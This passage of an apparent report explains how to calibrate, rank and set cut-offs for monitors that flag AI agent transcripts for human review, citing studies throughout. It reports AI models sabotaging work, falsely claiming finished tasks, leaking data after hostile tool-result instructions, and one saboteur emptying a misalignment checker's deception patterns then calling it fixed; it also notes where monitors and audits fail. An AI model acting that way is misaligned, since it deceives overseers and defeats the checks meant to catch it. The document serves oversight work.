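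Counting a monitor's distinct scores is also worth doing, since it requires no labels. In one run of the Oxford study, a model used up its output limit on reasoning before it reached a score, and the software recorded the lowest score instead. The run produced 10 distinct scores and an AUC of 0.500, compared with 303 distinct scores and an AUC of 0.967 when the researchers turned reasoning off.

### What studies of calibration have found

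Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions with similar confidence and, in each group, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were correct. They average these gaps, weighted by group size. An error of 0.13 means that confidence differs from accuracy by 13 percentage points on average.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues at Meta, 2025) studied language models that choose the better of two answers and state their confidence in the choice. On tasks with objectively correct answers, the stated confidence of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an error of 0.131. A probe trained on the model's activations to predict whether the model had chosen correctly had an error of 0.025.

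On an easier benchmark held out from training, the probe did worse, with an error of 0.067 compared with 0.045. The researchers attribute this to the judges' overconfidence, which does little harm when nearly all the verdicts are right. Calibration depends on the cases as well as the monitor, so good results on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

Calibration varies among safety classifiers. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the classifier Qwen3Guard ranks unsafe text well but has a high calibration error and is often wrong with more than 90% confidence. Its scores resemble the inflated ones in the example. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found its activation-based monitors reasonably well calibrated. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* selected a probe's most uncertain cases to send to a language model. Because the probe was imperfectly calibrated,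 the paper used the cases closest to the median score instead of those closest to 0.5.

None of these studies measured calibration at a base rate near 1 in 50,000. Expected calibration error would be a poor measure at that rate, because a monitor that scored every transcript 0 would have an error of only 0.00002. The developer's top 200 transcripts are 0.02% of the total, so even if all of them scored 1 and none contained misbehavior, they would add only 0.0002 to the error. A developer who cares about those 200 should measure their calibration separately.

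### Three ways to repair the probabilities

Platt scaling corrects scores with a smooth curve. The developer starts with transcripts that people have labeled as misbehaving or harmless. For each score s between 0 and 1, the corrected probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where x = a × ln(s/(1 − s)) + b.

The expression ln(s/(1 − s)) is the logarithm of the score's odds. A computer finds the values of a and b that make the labels most probable. Changing b raises or lowers all the probabilities, while changing a spreads them out or pulls them together.

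Suppose the best values are a = 0.5 and b = −2. A score of 0.9 has log odds of 2.20, so x = 0.5 × 2.20 − 2 = −0.90 and the corrected probability is 0.29. The transcripts stay in the same order as long as a is positive. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that fixes b at zero and fits only a. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, it cut a non-reasoning classifier's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

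Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of misbehavior. The developer sorts the labeled transcripts from lowest score to highest and assigns 1 to each transcript that shows misbehavior and 0 to each harmless one. Wherever a number is higher than the next, the developer replaces both with their average, and keeps merging neighbors this way until the numbers never decrease.

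With the inflated scores in the example, the sequence from E up to A is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. It never falls, so the harmless transcripts get a probability of 0 and the misbehaving ones get 1. With the scrambled scores, the sequence is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. Merging turns it into ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, ½, ½. These probabilities match the labels on average, but B now ties with the harmless C, and A is still below both. Since isotonic regression creates ties, a developer who uses it should still rank transcripts by their original scores.

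Both methods produce probabilities that suit the labeled set. If half of that set contains misbehavior, the probabilities will be far too high for real traffic. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, address this problem with a correction that follows from Bayes' rule. If p is the probability at the old base rate π, and π′ is the new base rate, the corrected probability is

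p′ = p(π′/π) / [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)].

Suppose a transcript has a calibrated misbehavior probability of p = 0.9 in a balanced test set, so π = 0.5, and the developer's base rate is π′ = 0.00002. Then p(π′/π) = 0.9 × 0.00004 = 0.000036, and (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π) = 0.1 × 1.99996 = 0.199996. The corrected probability is 0.000036/0.200032, or about 0.018%. Even a probability of 0.999 becomes only about 2%, though the correction keeps the transcripts in the same order.

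The formula assumes that only the proportions have changed, so misbehaving and harmless transcripts must each still look like those in the labeled set. The developer also needs the new base rate. If it is unknown, the developer can guess it, correct all the scores using that guess, take their average as the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing. But if harmless transcripts score slightly higher than they did in the test set, for instance because the agents have new tasks, this procedure will overestimate the base rate.

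### How well the repairs carry over to new tasks

Afrin and Shihab tested methods for recalibrating language models' estimates of the probability that an answer is correct. They fitted each method on one kind of task, such as mathematics, and applied it to another, such as summarization. The main experiment used eight small models and 448 combinations of model and tasks. They measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. Before recalibration, the Brier score averaged 0.414, worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by always estimating 0.5.

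| Repair | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling from the old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression from the old task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt scaling with base-rate correction | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling with 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

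The base-rate correction assumes that only the base rate changes. It helped in a simulation where this was true, but real changes of task broke the assumption. None of the repairs raised the average AUC above the original 0.611.

Correcting the scores can also make decisions worse if the developer doesn't change the cut-off. In one test, the researchers accepted answers that scored at least 0.5. Platt scaling lowered many scores, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the penalty they assigned to the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

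The most successful repair used only 16 labels from the new task, but the developer in the running example can't easily copy it. At a base rate of 1 in 50,000, 16 random transcripts have about a 0.03% chance of including any misbehavior.

### Why a handful of known cases is not enough

Suppose the developer knows of five real cases of sabotage, and the monitor scored four of them above 0.95. The estimated sensitivity at that cut-off is 80%, but an estimate from five cases is imprecise. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99.5%. If the true sensitivity were 28%, the monitor would catch four or more of five cases only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 99.5%, the monitor would catch four or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Even if the monitor had caught all five, the interval would run from 48% to 100%.

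The developer can narrow the interval for the false-positive rate by testing more harmless transcripts, which are much easier to collect than transcripts of misbehavior. Narrowing the interval for sensitivity requires more transcripts of misbehavior.

The uncertainty about sensitivity carries over to any corrected probability. Suppose 0.1% of harmless transcripts also score above 0.95. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.001 = 800. At a base rate of 1 in 50,000, a transcript with such a score has a 1.6% chance of containing misbehavior. Replacing 0.8 with the low or high end of the interval for sensitivity changes that chance to 0.6% or 2.0%.

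The base rate is even harder to estimate. If the five cases came from a random sample of 250,000 transcripts, the estimate would be 1 in 50,000, with an interval from about 1 in 154,000 to 1 in 21,000. Reading that sample would take the reviewers 24 years. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends including the uncertainty from the labeled set when reporting a corrected rate. With five positives, that may be the largest source of uncertainty.

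Having few positives also makes the fitted curves unreliable. In isotonic regression, if the highest-scoring labeled transcript happens to contain misbehavior, every new transcript with an equal or higher score gets a probability of 1. In Platt scaling, one unusual case among five can change a and b considerably. In about a fifth of Afrin and Shihab's Platt fits, a was below 0.01, which gives nearly every case the same probability. Each fit used only 24 labeled examples, often with very few of one kind.

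Failed corrections can also be hard to detect. The same researchers devised a statistical test that rejects a correction only when its error must be too large. With 1,024 labels from the new task, the test detected 13% of the bad corrections.

Constructing more positives, for example by asking a language model to write them, can help a monitor rank transcripts. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognize spam from one to ten real examples and many harmless ones. Doubling the positives with AI-written examples raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by about 10 percentage points, roughly as much as doubling the real ones. But 10 or 20 times as many positives made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the style of the model that wrote the examples. Some of the generated examples were also very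 similar to one another. Spam is easier to detect than sabotage, and the study did not measure calibration.

Adding constructed positives can narrow a confidence interval without providing more information about real misbehavior. Suppose the developer adds 95 constructed cases to the five real ones and the monitor catches 80 of the 100. The interval for the share it catches is now 71% to 87%. But if it caught 78 of the constructed cases and only two of the real ones, the interval for real misbehavior is 5% to 85%. The narrow interval applies to real misbehavior only if the constructed cases are equally hard to detect, and it overstates the evidence if many of them are variations on the same few. The developer should report the two groups separately. Adding positives also changes the base rate of the labeled set, so the probabilities need another correction.

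Even a very large constructed training set may not help with a different kind of misbehavior. Yang and colleagues built 153,581 training examples, choosing misbehavior that was fairly easy to construct, and trained a small model on them. Training it only on insecure code cut the share of such code that it missed from 59% to zero, with a false-positive rate of 3%, but it then missed 86% of the specification gaming in coding tasks. After training on the full set, it missed 70% of the specification gaming that it had not seen in training, up from 49% before any training.

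## When is the right order enough, and when is it not?

A developer who knows of only a few real cases of misbehavior can't turn a monitor's scores into reliable probabilities, but may not need to when choosing which transcripts to read. Suppose review capacity is fixed, every transcript takes equally long to read, every case of misbehavior is equally serious, and reviewers are equally likely to recognize each case. Then knowing the order of the probabilities is as useful for this choice as knowing the probabilities.

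### The result and its proof

Let p(a) be the probability that transcript a contains misbehavior, given what the monitor measured. Let q be the probability that a reviewer who reads a misbehaving transcript recognizes the misbehavior. If reviewers read k transcripts, the expected number of misbehaving transcripts they catch is q times the sum of p(a) over those k transcripts.

If a list of k transcripts includes transcript b but leaves out transcript a, which is more likely to contain misbehavior, replacing b with a raises the expected catches by q × (p(a) − p(b)). The developer can repeat this until the list holds the k transcripts most likely to contain misbehavior. Since every replacement raises the expected catches, no other list can do better.

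Applying an increasing transformation to the probabilities doesn't change the list, because it never changes which of two transcripts comes first. So a monitor's scores can be badly wrong as probabilities, like the inflated scores in the earlier example, without changing which transcripts reviewers read.

The order doesn't have to be perfect either. If reviewers can read 200 transcripts, only ranking errors that move a transcript into or out of the top 200 matter. Each such error lowers the expected number of catches by q times the difference in probability of misbehavior between the transcript left out and the one read in its place, so swapping two transcripts with similar probabilities makes little difference.

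Search researchers call this rule the probability ranking principle. *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (Robertson, 1977) shows that it holds only under certain assumptions. *Ranking the Best Instances* (Clémençon and Vayatis, 2007) proves a version of it. Among all rules that select a fixed share of cases, the one that selects the most probable cases makes the fewest errors.

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, proved a similar result for teams that don't know in advance how many cases they can review, such as a bank's fraud investigators. They showed, also by swapping cases, that the team should start with the most promising case and work down. If the developer's reviewers follow this order and lose a day to other work, they miss only the least promising transcripts on their list.

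All of this assumes that a higher score means a higher probability of misbehavior. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, calls this condition monotonicity and notes that it is equivalent to a likelihood ratio that never falls as the score rises. A monitor can violate this condition among its highest scores. Suppose 200 transcripts score 10 and another 200 score 9. Most of the 10s come from staff who build tests for deception, and only one of the 10s contains misbehavior, while four of the 9s do. Reviewers who start with the 10s find one case in the first 200 transcripts, but they would find four if they started with the 9s. Rescaling the scores with an increasing formula can't help, because it keeps the 10s above the 9s. The developer has to learn from past reviews that the 9s contain misbehavior more often, and rank them above the 10s.

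### The Neyman–Pearson lemma and changes in the base rate

The proof above fixes the number of transcripts people read, while the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, fixes the false-positive rate. By this lemma, the test that flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios has the highest sensitivity of all tests with the same false-positive rate.

Both results lead to the same order. A transcript's odds of misbehavior are the prior odds times its likelihood ratio, so sorting by probability is the same as sorting by likelihood ratio if every transcript in the batch has the same prior odds. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* uses the lemma to prove that no other order gives a higher ROC curve at any point. The same list is therefore best for 200 slots, 2,000 slots or any other capacity. The scores that produce this list are the increasing transformations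 of the probability, as *Active Bipartite Ranking with Smooth Posterior Distributions* (2026) notes, so a score does not have to be calibrated to produce it.

The result applies only to the information the monitor has. A monitor that also reads the chain of thought could still produce a better list than one that reads only actions.

For the same reason, a change in the base rate alone leaves the order intact. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, apply the base-rate correction to medical risk scores, where it multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. If serious misbehavior becomes ten times as common, rising from 1 in 50,000 transcripts to 1 in 5,000, a transcript's 2% chance of misbehavior rises to about 17%, and another's 0.5% chance rises to about 5%. The first transcript still ranks higher. Other changes in the traffic can change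 the order.

### Measures for the top of a list

A developer who reads 200 transcripts should judge a monitor by those 200. Precision at k is the share of the first k transcripts that contain misbehavior. Recall at k is the share of all such transcripts that appear among the first k. If six of the week's 20 cases are in the top 200, precision at 200 is 3% and recall at 200 is 30%. A perfect ranking would have a precision at 200 of only 10%, because there are 20 cases to find.

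The developer can estimate precision at 200 by reading the 200 transcripts. Calculating recall at 200 also requires the total number of cases, which nobody knows. But the developer can compare two monitors on the same week's transcripts without knowing the total, because the monitor with more cases in its top 200 has both higher precision and higher recall. With numbers this small, though, a lead of six cases to four in one week could easily be luck.

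Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-positive rate. *Lower-Left Partial AUC* (2024), a paper on recommendation systems, explains that it compares the relevant items with only the highest-scoring irrelevant ones. A sensible limit for the developer is 0.02%, which corresponds to the 200 highest-scoring harmless transcripts. Dividing the area by 0.0002 gives the chance that a randomly chosen misbehaving transcript outscores a randomly chosen one of those 200.

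Partial AUC can distinguish between monitors that have the same AUC. Two monitors described earlier both had an AUC of 0.96. The one that ranked 40,000 harmless transcripts above all 20 misbehaving ones has a scaled partial AUC of 0, while the one that put 19 of the 20 at the very top has a scaled partial AUC of 0.95.

Baranovski shows that the ordinary AUC is so insensitive to the top of the list because it gives equal weight to every share of the transcripts a developer could read, starting with the highest scores. The AUC equals exactly one half plus the average, over all these shares, of the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Reading the top 0.02% or less therefore gets one five-thousandth of the weight, while reading more than half of the transcripts, which no developer will ever do, gets half of it.

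Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared how well monitors detect false success at equal review capacity. False success means an agent says it has finished a task but the system's records show otherwise, as when an airline agent reports a refund that does not exist in the database. On a customer-service benchmark, language models judging the transcripts never exceeded an AUC of 0.65, because they took confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. Across the study's two benchmarks, such classifiers found four to eight times as many false successes as the best language-model judge when both flagged the same share of runs.

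Advani recommends them as triage signals, but they had the considerable advantage of being trained on labeled runs from the same benchmark. A developer looking for rare sabotage has no comparable training set.

Training can also target the top of the list. Ordinary classifier training gives cases that nobody will investigate as much weight as the most suspicious ones. Vanderschueren and colleagues instead trained models to maximize the expected profit from the cases a team would have time to investigate, and got higher profit and precision on a range of business data.

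### Unequal harm and unequal detection

Suppose one transcript has a 10% chance of containing a trivial fault, such as a false claim to have tidied up a file, and another has a 1% chance of containing sabotage that leads to a disaster. If the fault does 1 unit of harm and the disaster does 1,000, the expected harm is 0.1 units for the first transcript and 10 units for the second. Sorting by probability would rank the first transcript higher, even though the second has 100 times the expected harm.

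The swapping proof still works if the developer replaces each probability with probability times harm, but knowing the order of the probabilities is then no longer enough to rank the transcripts. Suppose the disaster is only 50 times as harmful as the fault, so that the true expected harm is 0.1 for the fault and 0.5 for the disaster. If the monitor reports the square of each probability, its scores are 0.01 for the fault and 0.0001 for the disaster. Multiplying by harm gives 0.01 and 0.005, so the trivial fault again ranks first. To combine likelihood with harm, a developer needs calibrated scores, or at least scores that are all wrong by the same factor.

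Flores and colleagues point out that a decision based on costs doesn't require every probability to be accurate. If a doctor should treat patients whose risk is above 5%, the score only has to separate patients above 5% from those below. That is still hard for sabotage, where the relevant risks may be a small fraction of 1%.

Separating cases by severity avoids the problem. The developer can use one monitor for sabotage and another for overstated success, give each its own queue, and assign 150 review slots to the first and 50 to the second. If the cases in each queue are about equally serious, ranking them in the right order is enough. Dividing the slots between queues still requires a judgment about harm, which the scores cannot provide.

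Reviewers' accuracy can vary as much as harm does. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human expert ran ten AI safety experiments both honestly and with sabotage. The sabotaged versions contained 33 flaws, such as badly chosen training methods and misleading presentation of results. Auditors who examined the records fully identified a flaw in only 17% of the cases where they could have. Two of the flaws were fully identified by most auditors who encountered them, but nobody even partially identified 16 others.

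If reviewers recognize 17% of subtle research sabotage and 90% of faked test results, reading a transcript with a 10% chance of sabotage yields 0.017 expected catches, while reading one with a 5% chance of a faked result yields 0.045. Maximizing catches would mean reading the second transcript first and, over time, never reading the transcripts where sabotage is hardest to see. That would be a bad policy because it ignores how much each catch matters. It makes more sense to put suspected sabotage in a separate queue with specialist reviewers and more time per transcript, which requires only a ranking.

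### Merging several sources into one list

The prior odds of misbehavior can be left out of the ranking only when they are the same for every transcript. Suppose 990,000 of the developer's weekly transcripts come from customers and 10,000 from internal research agents, and ten transcripts from each source contain misbehavior. For both sources, the monitor gives its top score to 50% of transcripts with misbehavior and 0.1% of those without, and its second-highest score to another 30% and 1%, respectively.

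| Source and score | Misbehaving | Harmless | Share misbehaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, top score | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Research, second score | 3 | 100 | 2.9% |
| Customers, top score | 5 | 990 | 0.5% |
| Customers, second score | 3 | 9,900 | 0.03% |

If the developer merges the two sources and sorts by score, 1,010 transcripts tie for the top score, and ten of them contain misbehavior. Reviewers who pick 200 of these at random find about two of the ten. If they follow the order in the table, they read 118 research transcripts and 82 customer transcripts, and find about 8.4 that contain misbehavior. The scores are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from knowing that a research transcript with the second-highest score is more likely to contain misbehavior than a customer transcript with the top score.

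To build that order, the developer needs to know roughly how the two base rates compare. Here the likelihood ratio is 500 for the top score and 30 for the second, so the table's order is right whenever misbehavior is more than about 17 times as common among the research agents. A developer who doesn't know how the base rates compare can use separate queues. With 100 slots for each source, reviewers find about 8.0 cases, nearly as many as with the best order. But if misbehavior were equally common in both sources, reviewers would find about 1.1 cases a week with this even split, compared with 2.0 with the merged list.

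Measuring a monitor's performance on each source separately does not reveal this problem. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, show that the overall AUC is a weighted average of comparisons within groups and comparisons between them. They trained a model on data about criminal defendants to separate people who did not reoffend from people who committed another violent crime. Within each group it ranked people about equally well, with an AUC of 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for White defendants. But in pairs drawn from different groups, the defendant who did not reoffend got the better score 60% of the time when that defendant was Black and the other was White, and 81% of the time when the groups were reversed.

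The scores in that study were well calibrated within each group, so such a gap doesn't prove that the merged order finds fewer cases. When base rates differ, even a ranking by correct probabilities places misbehaving members of the low-rate group lower on the list. Likewise, the best order in the table finds eight of the ten research cases but only about 0.4 of the ten customer cases. A developer that owes its customers some protection has to reserve slots for their transcripts, even if this lowers the total number of cases found.

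Merging scores from different monitors is harder still. One monitor in the Oxford study gave its highest score to 15% of harmless transcripts, while another, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave a 10 to none of them. If a developer rescaled both monitors' scores to run from 0 to 1 and merged them, harmless transcripts scored by the first monitor would fill the top of the combined list.

One partial fix is to replace each score with its percentile, the share of the monitor's transcripts that score lower. This requires no labels and stops a monitor from dominating the list just because it gives high scores, but it gives a useless monitor as many places at the top as an excellent one. A full fix would convert every score to a likelihood ratio, which requires known cases of misbehavior for each monitor. Separate queues don't require known cases, and after some months the developer can move review slots to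 the queue where reviewers have found more misbehavior, provided that the cases in both queues are about equally serious.

### Long transcripts and near-copies

Sorting transcripts by their probability of misbehavior can use review time poorly when their lengths differ, and they can range from a page to millions of tokens. Suppose a reviewer has four hours. One long transcript has a 5% chance of containing misbehavior and would take all four hours to review. Sixteen short ones have a 1% chance each and take 15 minutes apiece. Sorting by probability puts the long transcript first, so the reviewer would find 0.05 cases on average, compared with 0.16 from reviewing the sixteen short ones.

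*A New Ranking Principle for Multimedia Information Retrieval* deals with searchers who have a fixed amount of time instead of a fixed number of documents. It shows that the probability ranking principle is the special case in which every document takes equally long to inspect. When times vary, a good rule is to sort by probability divided by reading time, which again requires calibrated scores. (The rule can waste a little time at the end, when the next transcript is too long for the minutes left.)

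Sorting this way would also push the transcript of an agent that spreads its sabotage over a very long run far down the list, because the transcript takes so long to read. A separate queue for long transcripts, with its own weekly review hours, prevents this and only requires the monitor to rank transcripts correctly within each queue.

Near-copies cause a different kind of failure. The swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face left about 1,300 transcripts. If those transcripts had the highest scores, they would fill the developer's 200 slots with evidence of one incident for more than six weeks.

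Suppose the top 200 transcripts are copies of the same run, and there is a 40% chance that all of them contain misbehavior; otherwise, none do. Many unrelated transcripts rank lower, each with a 1% chance of containing misbehavior. The table compares reading all 200 copies with reading one copy and 199 of the unrelated transcripts, assuming that reviewers recognize any misbehavior they read.

| | 200 copies | One copy and 199 others |
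|---|---|---|
| Expected misbehaving transcripts | 80 | 2.4 |
| Expected separate incidents | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Chance of finding nothing | 60% | 8% |

The central result still holds here, since reading the copies maximizes the expected number of misbehaving transcripts that reviewers find, but that is no longer the developer's goal. According to Robertson, the main difficulty with the probability ranking principle is that it treats each document independently. Chen and Karger (2006), in *Less is More*, note that the principle is provably optimal for finding as many relevant documents as possible, but not for a user who would be satisfied with a few. *Dynamic Information Retrieval* (2016) gives an example in which a document less likely to be relevant should rank higher because it covers a different topic.

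The developer can fix this problem without calibration by grouping transcripts that share a task, a user or long passages of text. Reviewers then read the highest-scoring transcript from each group. If it contains misbehavior, they read the others in the group to learn how far the incident spread. The groups shouldn't be too broad, because reviewers could miss one sabotaged run grouped with fifty harmless runs of the same task.

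### Decisions that an order cannot settle

Some transcript will rank first even in a week without any misbehavior, so a transcript's rank can't justify blocking an agent automatically. A blocking system also has to act on each request as it arrives, before there is a batch to compare it with. It needs a score cut-off with a known false-positive rate, and a monitor that ranks well may not have one.

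Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read an agent's activations after it had received a hostile instruction hidden in a tool result. Each test case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. One monitor had an AUC of 0.92 for predicting which attempts would carry out the instruction. Gao used separate cases to set a cut-off at which harmless attempts should cause a false alarm in no more than 5% of cases. On the test cases, the monitor caught none of the 38 in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once. For two other monitors, cut-offs intended to limit false alarms to 10% of cases led to false alarms in 19% and 20%. Gao treats the test as too small to settle the matter, having required in advance at least 40 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction.

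Part of this failure comes from applying a cut-off set on earlier data to new data. A developer who reads the top 200 transcripts on each week's list doesn't have to do this, but blocking requires it. Gao shows that setting a 5% limit on false alarms with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. By the same formula, a 0.02% limit takes about 15,000.

A developer also can't use the order alone to decide how many reviewers to hire. That depends on how many more cases the extra reviewers would find, and the same ranking could have five misbehaving transcripts in places 201 to 400 or none. Records of past reviews help somewhat. If reviewers have found as many cases in places 151 to 200 as in places 1 to 50, reading further is probably worthwhile. But if they find only a few cases a week, it may take months to see such a pattern.

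A ranking also can't show that a system is free of misbehavior. Suppose a monitor's recall at 200 is 30%. If a week's transcripts include one act of sabotage, reviewers who read the top 200 will find nothing 70% of the time, even if they recognize all the misbehavior they read. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raises a similar doubt about Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but noted that the tests had missed some minor misbehavior and that the model might have recognized them as tests. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

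### An audit of three saboteurs

Ranking is more promising for finding a saboteur, because a few clear examples can be enough. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this at Anthropic with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three to sabotage the company's work, and the other two were benign. They produced the training examples by instructing a model to sabotage tasks, then removing the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the transcripts. For two of the saboteurs, that model was told to be subtle, and for the third, it was told to do as much damage as possible.

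An automated auditing agent then ran the models through simulated tasks, using about 700 starting instructions, and produced about 2,100 transcripts. It scored each transcript for several kinds of bad behavior, averaged the scores for each model and wrote a summary. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to identify them.

Only the most destructive saboteur stood out in the averages. The other two looked much like the benign models, and they didn't stand out as saboteurs in the summaries either. When the researcher read the transcripts with the highest scores, he found clear sabotage by all three. In one transcript, the model had to repair a crashing program that checks AI outputs for signs of misalignment. The model emptied the program's lists of patterns for deception and self-preservation, then reported that the program was fixed. The researcher put the chance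 of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

An average can hide a few terrible transcripts. If 990 transcripts score 2 and ten score 10, the average is only 2.08, but a reviewer would read those ten first. In Anthropic's test, the scores of individual transcripts almost always picked out the sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues caution that the absolute scores have no meaning, since they depend on an arbitrary mix of test prompts. The researcher could still use them because he only needed to know where to start. One of the most useful scores measured bizarre behavior rather than sabotage.

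The comparison somewhat understated how well the averages can identify saboteurs. Training had made even the benign models behave worse than the version of Claude that Anthropic sells, and the benign models' erratic behavior hid the saboteurs' higher scores. Treutlein and colleagues say the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the commercial version.

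The test also included too few models to give a reliable detection rate. Three successes out of three give a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 100%, and all three came from a single researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits. The auditing agent was trying to provoke misbehavior, so the transcripts contained far more of it than ordinary traffic would.

The most important limitation is that the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. A model that recognized the audit could behave well until it was over. A model could also do slightly worse work in ways that look like honest mistakes, so no single transcript would be convincing evidence of sabotage. Auditors might then have to compare average performance across many tasks instead of reading the top-ranked transcripts.

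Shenoy and colleagues tested people on sabotage that was much harder to see. Their 25 auditors had 90 minutes per experiment, could use AI assistants and run their own experiments, and knew that half of the records contained sabotage. The auditors' suspicion ratings had an AUC of 0.59, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.77 that includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The best AI auditors reached about 0.74, but the test was too small to show that they were better than people. A single expert carried out all the sabotage and knew each experiment's honest result beforehand, which a real saboteur might not. Still, if reviewers can do little better than guess whether a transcript contains sabotage, a monitor that ranks it first will not help them much.

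## How should the cut-off be chosen?

A developer can decide how far down the ranked list reviewers should read based on how many transcripts they have time for, how many harmless transcripts it is willing to flag, or whether the next transcript is worth the time it takes to read. Only the third method needs calibrated probabilities.

### Filling the review slots

Under the capacity rule, reviewers read the 200 highest-ranked transcripts each week. If these include 10 of the week's 20 misbehaving transcripts, the other 190 are false alarms, so precision is 5% and recall is 50%.

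The rule uses only the order of the scores and the number of review slots. The developer doesn't need labeled transcripts, the base rate, or the false-positive rate. If an update to the monitor raises every score, the reviewers' workload stays the same.

The drawback is that the length of the list doesn't depend on how suspicious the transcripts are. Reviewers read 200 transcripts a week whether there was no misbehavior that week or a swarm of agents left a thousand bad transcripts.

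### Setting the cut-off from harmless transcripts

Under the false-positive rule, the developer picks a score that only a small share of harmless transcripts exceed. If that share is 0.02%, the monitor raises about 200 false alarms a week. The developer needs a recent sample of harmless transcripts and must also decide how many false alarms to accept. Because the cut-off stays fixed, the system can apply it to each transcript as it arrives, and a sudden rise in flags is itself a warning.

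Pramod and colleagues set cut-offs this way because the false-positive rate then stays the same however common misuse is. They note that the rate a developer can accept depends on review capacity, not on a target for precision. The rarity of misuse also makes the sample easier to collect. At a base rate of 1 in 50,000, a random sample of 5,000 transcripts has about a 90% chance of containing no misbehavior, so the developer can use unlabeled traffic. If a misbehaving transcript with a high score is in the sample, it raises the cut-off, which leads to fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

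The false-alarm rate has to apply to the unit that reviewers will read, whether that is a single call or a whole episode. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect the moment when an agent gives in to an attempt to recruit it and leaks information. The cut-off allowed false alarms on 5% of individual calls, and 59% of episodes had at least one flag. That share would have been about 69% if the flags had been independent, but they cluster in the same episodes. A stricter cut-off, set for whole episodes, caught only 26% of the leaking episodes by their first leak. The paper also found that a cut-off set on the probe's own training episodes did not work on new ones, so a developer should set it using harmless transcripts that were not used to train the monitor.

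### When is the next transcript worth reading?

Under the cost rule, reviewers read a transcript whenever

p × H > C,

where p is the probability that it contains misbehavior, H is the harm that reading it would avoid if it does, and C is the cost of reading it. If a review costs $50 and would avoid $1 million of harm, p has to exceed 50/1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000.

The avoided harm is usually much smaller than the total damage. Suppose an incident does $10 million of damage, reviewers recognize half of such incidents, and a fifth of the damage can still be prevented when they do. The avoided harm is then $1 million per incident on average.

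The rule applies to the last transcript reviewers read, not to the average one. Suppose the 20 misbehaving transcripts are spread through the ranking as follows.

| Place in the ranking | Misbehaving | Chance for each transcript | Harm avoided per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | 10 | 1 in 20 | $50,000 |
| 201 to 2,000 | 4 | 1 in 450 | $2,222 |
| 2,001 to 20,000 | 3 | 1 in 6,000 | $167 |
| 20,001 to 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 40,000 | $25 |
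| 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 900,000 | $1 |

At $50 a review, reviewers should stop after the 20,000 highest-ranked transcripts. Reviewing the next 80,000 would cost $4 million and avoid only $2 million of harm, even though about 1 in 5,300 of all 100,000 transcripts would contain misbehavior, well above the break-even rate of 1 in 20,000.

Low precision is therefore a poor reason to stop reading. Only 0.085% of the first 20,000 transcripts contain misbehavior, yet reading them all would cost $1 million and avoid $17 million of harm. The developer can't do this because it would need a hundred times as many reviewers. With only 200 slots, the main drawback of reading one transcript is that another goes unread, and sorting by score already accounts for this by giving the slots to the highest-scoring transcripts.

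The $1 million is a guess, and medical statisticians concede that their own version of the rule also relies on guesses. *Decision curve analysis revisited* calls the ratio of loss to profit typically subjective, and *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says that in most applications nobody can measure either quantity. It therefore helps to see how far the cut-off moves when the guess changes.

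| Harm avoided | Lowest chance worth a $50 review | Reviewers stop at place |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 200 | 200 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 20,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 200,000 | 100,000 |
| $100 million | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

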